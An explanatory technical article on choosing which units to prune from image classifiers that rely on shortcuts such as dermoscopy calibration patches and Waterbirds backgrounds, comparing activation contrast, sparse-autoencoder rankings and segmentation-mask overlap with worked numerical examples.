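# Choosing which units to prune from a classifier that relies on a shortcut: activation contrast, segmentation masks and attribution

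## What does it mean to prune the units behind a shortcut?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and training favours any feature that predicts the labels, relevant or not. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the classifier should recognise. A well-studied example is the coloured calibration patch that lies on the skin beside the lesion in many photographs in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on a selection from this archive in which 47% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a patch. Such a classifier learns to treat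 the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

A malignant lesion photographed next to a patch may then be classified as benign. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured this risk by pasting patches into 361 malignant test images, after discarding those where the patch covered part of the lesion. Their classifier recognised 88.6% of these images as malignant before the change and 19.1% after it. Filling the same areas with synthetic skin did not produce this drop, so the patch itself was the cause, not the loss of what it covered. When they painted over the patches in benign images, the estimated probability of cancer rose for 99.7% of those images, but only 21.1% were reclassified as malignant, so most of the benign classifications did not depend on the patch alone.

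Pruning is an attempt to repair a network like this by finding the internal units that carry information about the patch and switching them off.

### Units, the head, and what pruning removes

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the previous layer's output. A *unit* is a single neuron or convolutional channel, and its output for a given image is its *activation*. A convolutional channel scans the image for one learned pattern and produces a grid of activations, high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Towards the end, many networks average each grid to a single number. ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, has 512 of these numbers in its penultimate layer.

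The final layer, or *head*, turns them into one score per class, the *logit*, by a weighted sum:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest logit wins. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so we write $d$ for the benign logit minus the malignant one, and $v_i$ for unit $i$'s benign weight minus its malignant weight. A unit with a large positive $v_i$ moves the classification towards benign whenever it is active.

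*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with a constant, usually zero or the unit's own average, to see what changes. *Pruning* makes the removal permanent. For a unit in the penultimate layer it is enough to set the unit's weights in the head to zero, and everything else in the network stays as it was. Removing a channel from an earlier layer is a bigger intervention, since it blanks a whole grid of activations and thereby disturbs every later unit that drew on them. (Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller and faster. There they look for units that do nothing useful, whereas here the target is a unit that does something harmful.)

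Pruning is appealing mostly because it takes less work than retraining. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out that people may discover a shortcut only after training, perhaps when the model has been in use for some time, and that extracting a sound part of the trained network takes less work than training a new one. Their method, PruSC, is more elaborate than switching off a list of units. It learns which individual weights to keep, discards about half of the weights and then fine-tunes the rest. Nauta and colleagues instead adapted a second network to paint skin over the patches in the training images, then retrained the classifier on the cleaned set. This did not fully remove the shortcut, as pasting patches into malignant images still changed the retrained classifier's prediction to benign for 33.5% of them. Other repairs can also take little work. *Attribution-Guided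 Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports reducing an ISIC classifier's reliance on the patches with only ten cleaned images.

Pruning can only work if the network has also learned the *core features*, those that belong to the class itself, and represents them in units that are not pruned. There is some evidence that networks do learn core features. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On birds against the wrong background, it still classified 34% of landbirds and 22% of waterbirds correctly, whereas a classifier that used only the background would have got none right. On the second condition, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) shows last-layer units from an ISIC classifier, including one that responds to the patch, one that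 responds to the lesion, and one that responds to both. Pruning the mixed unit would remove information about the lesion as well as the patch.

### The two datasets and worst-group accuracy

The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, a dataset that, like ISIC, appears often in research on shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection, using the pixel outlines that came with it, and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set.

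Crossing the class with the shortcut gives four groups in each dataset. These are the counts that Le and colleagues used in 2025:

| Dataset | Class | Shortcut | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | benign | no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign | patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | malignant | no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant | patch (pasted in) | 0 | 821 |
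| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,037 | 642 |

The figures vary slightly between papers. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 for the Waterbirds training groups, which add up to the same 4,795. ISIC figures vary more because researchers draw their own selections from the archive; Nauta and colleagues retrieved 19,298 benign images and 2,506 malignant ones. None of these selections contains malignant images with patches, so researchers have to create such images for testing.

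*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, but calibration patches correlate with benign lesions in ISIC only because of who happened to photograph what. The more practical difference for pruning is that the patch is an *artifact*, a visible and localised shortcut that one can outline, paste in or paint over, while a background fills the picture around the bird.

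Average accuracy hides reliance on a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer most of the time. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird in 4,555 of 4,795 images, so a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time and wrong on every mismatched image. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network reached 97.3% on average, weighting the groups as in the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. Le and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 84% on average and 37% on malignant lesions with a patch, and a transformer, DeiT, reached 12% on its worst ISIC group.

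However, low worst-group accuracy can partly reflect labelling errors rather than a shortcut. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, as well as images whose background already contained another bird. After they corrected the labels and removed the images with a second bird, a standard network's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with the original 60%. Some of the original shortfall probably comes from bad labels, and pruning could not recover that part, whichever units were chosen.

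### Three ways to look for the units

A penultimate layer with 512 units has too many combinations to try them all, so researchers rank the units by one of three kinds of score and remove the top-ranked ones.

*Activation contrast* compares a unit's average activation between images with and without the artifact. It requires a label for each image indicating whether the artifact is present.

*Mask overlap* compares the part of the image where a unit is active with the part that the artifact occupies. This requires a pixel mask of the artifact. Waterbirds already has masks for its backgrounds from how it was made, but for ISIC someone has to segment the patches.

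*Unit attribution* estimates how much a unit contributes to an output by computing gradients or by passing relevance backwards from the output through the layers. The user has to choose the output, such as the benign logit, but needs to know about the artifact only when comparing images with and without it.

Each score tracks a different property of a unit. A unit may *respond to the artifact*, meaning its activation changes when the patch appears. It may *respond at the artifact's location*, meaning its activation is high where the patch lies. The *output may also depend on it*. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. Patches tend to lie near the edge of the image, so a unit that detects the image border will overlap with them without detecting patches. A unit that registers the image's overall colour may respond to a patch while being active everywhere. Either unit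 may have head weights so close to zero that the classifier's decision never depends on it.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) gives an extreme example of units that a network does not need. The method labels each unit according to the images that activate it. In a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite photographs by land use, 41.65% of the units in one late layer received the label "fishing". Pruning all of them left accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. This is odd after the loss of two-fifths of a layer, and one possible explanation is that these units are hardly ever active on satellite images. Yet "fishing" would rank first in a count of units by what they appear to detect.

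### What counts as the effect of a unit

To say that a unit carries the shortcut is to make a claim about what would happen without it. Take a set of images, each in two versions that differ only in the patch. Let $R$ be the average change in $d$, the benign logit minus the malignant one, when the patch goes in. This is the output's response to the artifact. Now ablate a set of units $S$ and measure the response again, calling it $R_{-S}$. The causal effect of those units on the shortcut is the difference:

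$$E(S) = R - R_{-S}$$

If $E(S)$ is close to $R$, nearly all of the patch's influence passed through the units. If $E(S)$ is close to zero, the influence passes through other parts of the network.

For a single unit in the penultimate layer, the effect is $v_i$ times the average change in the unit's activation when the patch is added. Suppose the patch raises one unit's activation from 0.5 to 2.5, but that unit has a $v_i$ of only 0.05, so it contributes 0.1 to the response. Another unit rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and has a $v_i$ of 2, so it contributes 0.8, eight times as much, although its activation changed only a fifth as far. These contributions add up in the penultimate layer but may not in earlier layers, where two units can be redundant. Ablating both then changes the response a great deal, even though ablating either alone changes it little. A causally used unit is therefore one whose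 ablation, alone or with others, changes how strongly the output responds to the shortcut.

A unit's effect on the response to the patch is different from its effect on accuracy. For example, a unit might have an activation of 1.5 on every image, with or without a patch, and a $v_i$ of 1. Setting it to zero lowers $d$ by 1.5 on every image, so the classifier labels more lesions malignant and accuracy on malignant images rises. The worst group in ISIC consists of malignant images, so worst-group accuracy rises too, even though the response to the patch is unchanged. Conversely, on a test set without patches, a unit that only detects patches can be removed without changing accuracy, even if it causes every patch-related mistake the classifier makes.

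Le and colleagues zeroed the head weights of those ResNet-18 units whose heatmaps, which show the pixels that drive a unit, fell mostly on the patch. Accuracy rose from 37% to 40% on malignant lesions with a patch, the worst group, and from 57% to 59% on those without one, so the gap shrank only from 20 points to 19. When they instead left the units in place and retrained the head on a set with equal numbers from each group, accuracy rose to 51% on malignant lesions with a patch and 75% on those without one, and the gap grew to 24 points. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 81%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from a general shift towards calling lesions malignant. Gaps in accuracy are a rough stand-in for $R$, since they depend on how many images lie near the decision boundary, but these give no sign that the retrained head relied less on the patch.

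*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also shows that accuracy on clean images is not enough to tell whether pruning has removed a shortcut. The researchers pruned 40 of the 512 penultimate units in a skin-lesion model, without retraining. They had linked these units to reddened skin, plasters and rulers. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but when they added a red tint to the test images, the pruned model's accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20%.

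## How does activation contrast rank units, and when does it pick the wrong ones?

Activation contrast is the cheapest of the three scores. Besides the artifact labels, it needs only one pass of every image through the network. For a convolutional channel, the activation is normally the average over its grid. The simplest form of the score is a difference between two means:

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_{i,1} - \bar a_{i,0}$$

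Here $\bar a_{i,1}$ is unit $i$'s mean activation on the $n_1$ images with the artifact, and $\bar a_{i,0}$ is its mean on the $n_0$ images without it. One sorts the units by $\Delta_i$ and prunes those with the largest values first. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons by the absolute value of this difference. Compared with two rankings derived from trained classifiers, this ranking more often selected neurons that the model used.

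Ranking by absolute value also picks out units whose activation falls when the artifact appears, and these can carry the shortcut too. Suppose a unit detects bare skin, and its activation drops from 1 to 0.2 when a patch covers the skin. If its $v_i$ (its benign head weight minus its malignant one) is −1, the drop moves the output 0.8 towards benign. Setting the unit to zero would stop it from responding to patches, but it would also treat every patch-free image roughly as if it had a patch, so the classifier would call more lesions benign. Replacing the activation with its patch-free mean avoids this. A ranking that discards the sign doesn't show which units have this problem, and *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports that the effect of zeroing neurons in language models can't be predicted from such a score.

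### Raw and standardised contrasts

The raw difference in mean activation favours units with large activations. For example, unit A might average 10 on 100 images with a patch and 9 on 100 images without one, with a standard deviation of 5 within each set. Unit B might average 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw difference is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks higher, even though its activation varies so much between images that the difference could easily be chance.

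The *t-value* corrects for this by dividing the difference by its standard error:

$$t_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{s_{i,1}^2/n_1 + s_{i,0}^2/n_0}}$$

where $s_{i,1}$ and $s_{i,0}$ are the unit's standard deviations within the two sets. This gives about 1.4 for A and 14 for B, and the order reverses.

A third version is the Pearson correlation between the unit's activations and a vector that has a 1 for each image with the artifact and a 0 for each image without it. For such a vector the correlation reduces to

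$$r_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the unit's standard deviation over all the images and $p$ is the share of images with the artifact. The square root is the same for every unit, so the correlation ranks units by $\Delta_i/\sigma_i$. It comes to 0.10 for A and 0.71 for B. Correlation and t-value put units in nearly the same order, and in exactly the same order if one computes the t-value with a single pooled variance. However, the t-value also grows with the number of images, so a cut-off chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another.

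Standardising removes the effect of a unit's scale, which is often arbitrary. In many networks, one can multiply a unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing any output. This raises the unit's raw contrast tenfold but leaves its t-value and correlation unchanged. However, the standardised scores measure how reliably a unit's activation differs between the two groups of images, not how large the difference is, so they can rank a unit highly when it barely affects the output. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.001 on every image with a patch and 0 on every other image has a correlation of 1, but with an ordinary head weight it does almost nothing to the output. Neither the raw nor the standardised contrast takes the head weight into account.

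### How the class gets into the contrast

A more serious error comes from the images. In Waterbirds the contrast compares birds on water with birds on land. Consider a unit that has an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, whatever the background. This is an ideal core-feature unit, and pruning it would be a disaster. Of the 1,222 training images on water, 1,037 show waterbirds, and of the 3,573 on land only 55 do. The unit's contrast is therefore

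$$\Delta = \frac{1037}{1037+185} - \frac{55}{55+3518} = 0.849 - 0.015 \approx 0.83$$

A unit that does detect water, though imperfectly, might have an activation of 1 on 70% of the water backgrounds and 0 on everything else. Its contrast would be 0.70, so the bird unit would rank above it. Standardising would not help, because the correlations are 0.87 for the bird unit and 0.80 for the water unit.

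The bird and the background are hard to tell apart as features because they seldom conflict in the training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that their roles can be reversed. A network trained on the same images to predict the background used the birds as a shortcut and did poorly where bird and background conflicted.

The error shrinks as the association between class and shortcut weakens. In the ISIC selection of Le and colleagues, all 5,526 training images with a patch are benign, but 6,314 of the 7,885 without one are benign too. A unit that responds only to benign lesions therefore gets a contrast of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. A unit that responds strongly to patches would rank above it, but one that responds only to patches of a single colour might not.

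### Three ways to take the class out

*Group balancing* computes the contrast separately within each class and averages the results with equal weight:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar a_i^{\text{waterbird, water}} - \bar a_i^{\text{waterbird, land}}) + (\bar a_i^{\text{landbird, water}} - \bar a_i^{\text{landbird, land}})\right]$$

For the bird unit, this score is ½[(1 − 1) + (0 − 0)] = 0. The water unit's score stays at 0.70 if the unit detects water equally well behind both kinds of bird. Drawing equal numbers of images from the four groups has the same effect. The weakness is that half of the score now depends on a difference involving the smallest group, which has only 55 waterbirds on land.

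ISIC has no malignant training images with patches, so balancing its groups would require creating some. *Comparison within one class* still works. It compares the 5,526 benign images that have a patch with the 6,314 that do not, and a unit that responds to benign lesions in general is equally active on both sets. This method assumes that units respond to a patch beside a malignant lesion as they do to one beside a benign lesion.

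Both corrections control only for the class. If clinics that use calibration patches also use different cameras or lighting, units that respond to lighting will show a contrast even within the benign images. Similarly, some Waterbirds backgrounds contain extra birds. If the ones on water tend to be waterbirds, a waterbird unit will be more active on water backgrounds even when the pasted bird is a landbird. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) therefore rebuilt the dataset without such backgrounds. In each of several models, it then took ten components that it had linked to location but not to bird class, and replaced the output of each with its mean. Worst-group accuracy rose in every model. Excluding candidates linked to the class is another safeguard against pruning the bird unit.

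*Paired images* remove everything that travels with the artifact. One takes $N$ images $x_j$ without the artifact, inserts it to make $x_j^+$, and averages the change:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[a_i(x_j^+) - a_i(x_j)\right]$$

Both images in a pair have the same bird or lesion, camera and lighting, so these don't affect the difference in a unit's activation. Pairs also require fewer images than comparing two separate sets. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10 across lesions but rises by exactly 0.5 whenever a patch is added. Detecting that rise would take hundreds of images with separate sets, but a handful of pairs would show it clearly. Every image has a background, so a pair for testing backgrounds has to show the same bird against two different ones, as Le and colleagues did for one of their Waterbirds test sets.

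### What an inserted artifact may bring with it

The paired contrast measures the response to an inserted artifact, which may differ from the response to a real one. A pasted patch has cut edges, which units that detect sharp edges will respond to, and its lighting may not match the photograph. The patch also covers whatever was underneath. Its size, colour and position should follow those of real patches. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (2025) describes a careful way to make test images. The researchers used background-removal software to cut patches out of unused training images, then layered them by hand onto photographs of malignant lesions, varying size, colour and location as in the training data. This still leaves artificial seams around the real patches. Pasting a piece of plain skin in the same way and subtracting the change it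 causes would remove much of the seams' effect.

Research on backdoor attacks shows that activation contrast can pick the wrong units when the images used for ranking don't contain the real shortcut. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network so that it gives a label of their choice to any image stamped with a small pattern, the *trigger*. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) assumed that defenders did not have the trigger, so it reconstructed an approximation by optimisation and stamped that on clean images. It then ranked the penultimate units by the gap in activation between clean and stamped images, and pruned those with the largest gaps first. In a traffic-sign classifier, pruning 30% of the units reduced the attack's success rate from 97.4% to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In a face-recognition network attacked by a different method, the same amount of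 pruning left the reconstructed trigger working only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. The two triggers activated different units, so the wrong ones had been pruned, and a test with the reconstructed trigger would have suggested that the repair had largely succeeded.

### Ranking the units of a sparse autoencoder

Even an unconfounded contrast is of limited use if the units are mixed. For example, Le and colleagues found units in their ISIC classifier that focus on the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

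A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes the penultimate activations $x$ of the classifier, expands them into a larger set of hidden units $h$, and reconstructs the original activations from these:

$$h = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total hidden activation:

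$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j}\lvert h_{ij}\rvert$$

with $M$ the number of images. The penalty makes it costly to have many hidden units active at once, so the SAE learns to describe each image with a few of them, and individual hidden units tend to become more specific than the classifier's own. Each has a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ that lists how much it adds to every penultimate unit. Zeroing one hidden unit therefore changes many penultimate units slightly. This is not pruning in the narrow sense, and the SAE has to stay in the network afterwards.

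In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) combined this with a correlation ranking. They fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ISIC and on Waterbirds, and trained an SAE with $\lambda = 0.7$ on the penultimate activations of each. They then correlated every SAE unit with a 0/1 vector marking which images contain the shortcut, set the top 1% of units to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged head. They repeated the experiments, including the SAE training, with three random seeds.

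They computed the correlations from 25, 50, 100 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups. Because the groups are equal in size, class and shortcut are uncorrelated, and a unit that responds only to the bird would score zero. In a second setting they used labelled images from one class only, which also keeps the class out of the contrast. For ISIC these were benign lesions with and without patches. For Waterbirds, the method description says they were waterbirds on both backgrounds, but the results section mentions landbirds.

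They compared the method with two others that need labels from all four groups. One is the head retraining introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The other is subsampling, which trains on equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for 25 / 50 / 100 / 200 labelled images per group.

| Dataset and network | Unchanged | SAE units zeroed, all groups | SAE units zeroed, one class | Head retrained | Subsampling |
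|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 / 54.1 / 56.5 / 58.9 | 51.6 / 53.5 / 55.1 / 57.1 | 47.0 / 52.2 / 58.4 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 53.1 / 59.7 / 66.5 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 / 74.6 / 74.8 | 74.3 / 74.2 / 74.3 / 74.6 | 20.6 / 30.3 / 58.4 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 38.4 / 61.6 / 58.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 / 48.1 / 50.7 / 50.3 | 45.6 / 45.5 / 49.5 / 47.4 | 58.4 / 56.0 / 58.2 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 67.1 / 71.6 / 72.1 |
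| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.5 / 82.9 / 83.6 | 81.8 / 83.9 / 83.5 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 80.6 / 83.3 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 61.6 / 56.1 / 76.2 |

For ResNet-50 on ISIC with 25 labels per group, zeroing 1% of the SAE units more than doubled worst-group accuracy, while retraining the head lowered it. Labels from benign images alone worked almost as well, which is useful because malignant images with patches are rare. According to the paper, only 0.5% of malignant ISIC images contain a patch. At that rate, a selection like that of Nauta and colleagues would include about a dozen such images. Ahsan and colleagues needed 300 for validation and testing, so most of those patches were presumably pasted in.

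The SAE method's advantage disappears with AlexNet. On ISIC, both alternatives do better than the SAE method with 100 or more labels per group. On Waterbirds, both do better at every number of labels, and subsampling leads by more than 20 points with 200 per group. Zeroing SAE units still raises AlexNet's worst-group accuracy considerably from a low 20.2%. Perhaps AlexNet's background information is spread over many more SAE units than the top 1%.

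Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) offer some support for that explanation in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked with models that embed images and text in a common space, and ranked SAE units by multiplying each unit's contrast by the similarity between its decoder column and a text description of the shortcut. In tests that included Waterbirds, removing everything in the activations along the selected units' decoder columns worked better than zeroing the units. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind shortcut features that the ranking has missed. Removing whole directions can also damage core features that lie close to them. With this method, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose from 42.2% to 68.4%. On Waterbirds it rose from 31.9% to 68.7% in one model but only from 41.4% to 52.8% in another. They attribute the difficulty of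 Waterbirds to backgrounds too varied for a short description to capture.

### How much of the gain comes from the ranking?

Ahsan and colleagues take the steady ResNet-50 results on ISIC as a sign that specific SAE units clearly encode the patch. This may be right, but such steady results would be surprising if the units were only weakly correlated with it. With 50 labelled images (25 per group), about 1% of unrelated units will have a correlation above 0.33 by chance. Unless the patch units are far above that, the top 1% should contain many accidental picks at 25 labels per group and fewer at 200, so accuracy should improve with more labels. Accuracy hardly changes, so either the patch units stand out very clearly or it does not matter much which units are pruned.

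The effect of zeroing more units is equally ambiguous. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rises sharply, then stays level until more than 70% of the SAE units are zeroed. The paper attributes this to a stable separation between shortcut and core features. However, SAEs often contain many units that are rarely or never active, and zeroing an inactive unit changes nothing. If most units in the middle of the ranking are inactive, the plateau would appear regardless of how well the ranking separates the rest.

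The paper reports neither of two controls that would help. One is a *matched random control*, which zeroes the same number of randomly chosen SAE units. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) shows the value of this control in a language model. The study ablated the neurons selected for each of 16 concepts at the end of training. This did more damage than ablating any of 320 random sets of the same size for only 8 of the concepts. A few random sets contained neurons that the model depended on heavily, so a single random draw would not have been enough.

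The *reconstruction-only control*, probably the more important one here, passes the activations through the SAE without zeroing anything. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the penalty on hidden activations tends to make it smaller than the original. Suppose the units of an ISIC classifier contribute 1.2 to the benign logit minus the malignant logit, and the constant term is −1. The difference is 0.2, so the classifier labels the lesion benign. If the SAE shrinks every activation by a fifth, the contribution falls to 0.96 and the difference to −0.04, so the classifier labels the lesion malignant. Such shrinkage could raise worst-group accuracy even if no units were ranked.

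Some evidence counts against this simple explanation. For ResNet-50 on ISIC with 25 labels per group, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. That is a total gain of about 46 points, 41 of them in the worst group. The other three groups together gained about 4 points, whereas a crude shift towards predicting malignant should have reduced accuracy on benign lesions a lot. But a gain on malignant lesions without patches could have offset a loss on benign ones. The sharp initial rise on Waterbirds would also support the ranking if the curve starts with the SAE in place and nothing zeroed, but the paper does not state whether it does. Until someone runs both controls, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the SAE and how much from the ranking.

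## How do segmentation masks rank units?

Mask overlap takes into account where in the image a unit is active, which activation contrast ignores. This can prevent the Waterbirds error described above, where a unit that detects waterbirds ranked high for water backgrounds. That unit is active on the bird and not on the water around it, so its activation hardly overlaps with a mask of the background. Mask overlap would therefore rank it low, no matter how strongly bird and background are correlated in the training images.

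### Network Dissection and intersection over union

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual measure of overlap in *Network Dissection*. They wanted to know what individual units detect, so they compared every convolutional unit in several networks with 1,197 visual concepts, using images that came with masks for most of them. The method treats a unit as an attempt to outline the concept, and scores the outline:

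1. Pass every image through the network and store the unit's grid of activations.
2. Pool the unit's activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. With 1,000 images and a 7 × 7 grid there are 49,000 activations, so 245 lie above the threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between grid points with weighted averages.
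4. Mark every pixel at or above the threshold as active.
5. Compare the active pixels with the mask, over the whole dataset.

The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where unit $k$ is active, and $L_c(x)$ is the set inside the mask of concept $c$. Suppose an image contains a patch of 400 pixels and the unit is active on 300 pixels, 200 of them on the patch. The union is 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.40.

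The IoU is computed from sums over all the images, so it depends on which images are included. Suppose a second image has no patch, but the unit is active on 500 of its pixels. Including it lowers the IoU to 200/1,000 = 0.20. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) applied the method to chest X-rays in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* and summed only over images that contain the concept, which would leave the IoU here at 0.40. For an artifact, it is better to include the images without it. Otherwise, if a unit is active along the image border, overlap with patches there raises its IoU, but activity along the borders of images without patches doesn't lower it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* suggests that an ISIC classifier has units that follow the image boundary.

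Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. They also had human raters check the labels of units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

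A high IoU does not show that the network relies on the unit. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Yet the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's outputs need not change. This supports looking at single units, since they match concepts much better than random mixtures do, but it also means that overlap depends on how a network arranges its information and not on how it uses it. Similarly, when Khakzar and colleagues gave rare diseases more weight in training, the number of detector units rose from 65 to 100, but the classifier's accuracy measures did not improve. They warn that a highly active unit need not contribute to the prediction, and they estimated contributions separately with gradients.

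### Where a mask of the artifact comes from

Public datasets have masks for cats and legs but seldom for artifacts such as calibration patches. An exception is the chest X-ray data that Khakzar and colleagues used, which include masks for medical apparatus as well as for lungs and disease. For eight diseases, though, they had only bounding boxes, which would fit many artifacts poorly. A diagonal ruler of 200 × 10 pixels covers 2,000 pixels, but its bounding box covers about 22,000, so a unit that outlined the ruler perfectly would score only 0.09.

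Simple image processing is sometimes enough to make a mask. *Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) describes a mask for bright sunlight in photographs of wheat. It marks pixels with values from 170 to 255, then blurs, shrinks and regrows the marked regions to clean them up. A similar rule might find calibration patches by their strong colours. Automatic segmentation is more flexible but makes mistakes. In *DDB* (2025), the masking model selected irrelevant regions in many photographs where the dog was small compared with the image or with other animals, and it had trouble identifying hair in portraits.

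Some mask errors are more harmful than others. If the masks miss a random part of each patch, every patch-detecting unit loses some IoU and the order stays roughly the same. If they regularly include part of the lesion, lesion-detecting units move up the list of units to prune.

Another option is to take the mask from the classifier's own heatmap. As *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) explains, MaskTune masks the regions with the highest scores in such a heatmap, on the assumption that a classifier focuses mostly on shortcuts. That would be circular as a basis for ranking. The heatmap shows what the classifier used, and if this includes the lesion, so does the mask. (Combining an independent mask with a heatmap for each unit is a different method, which comes later.)

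Masks are most accurate when the researcher inserts the artifact, because its pixels are then known exactly. With a mask of a real artifact, a researcher can also paint over the artifact and compute a paired activation contrast. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023) recommends *inpainting*, in which a generative model fills the region to match its surroundings, because a constant colour would make the image unlike the training data. It also notes that it is hard to produce a realistic image by inpainting when the region covers most of the image, so this works better for patches than for backgrounds.

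### Small artifacts, coarse grids and the threshold

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels fits inside one cell. If a unit is active only in that cell, and we ignore the smoothing from interpolation, its IoU is 400/1,024 = 0.39, even though it locates the patch as precisely as the grid allows. If the patch lies where four cells meet and the unit is active in all four, its IoU is about 0.10. This limit applies to every unit in the layer, so it need not change their order much. But earlier layers have finer grids, and a unit there can get a higher IoU just because its active region can fit the patch more closely. Ranking units from several layers in one list is therefore risky.

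The activation threshold also limits the score, because each unit is active on only about 0.5% of all pixels and cannot fully cover an artifact larger than that. If the artifact covers a share $q$ of all the pixels in the dataset, with $q$ above 0.005, the highest possible IoU is roughly $0.005/q$. In the ISIC training selection of Le and colleagues, 41% of the images contain a patch. If the average patch covered 5% of its image, $q$ would be about 0.02 and the limit about 0.24. In Waterbirds, about a quarter of the training images show water. If the water background fills 80% of each of these images, the limit is about 0.025, so even a unit active only on water would fall short of the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required.

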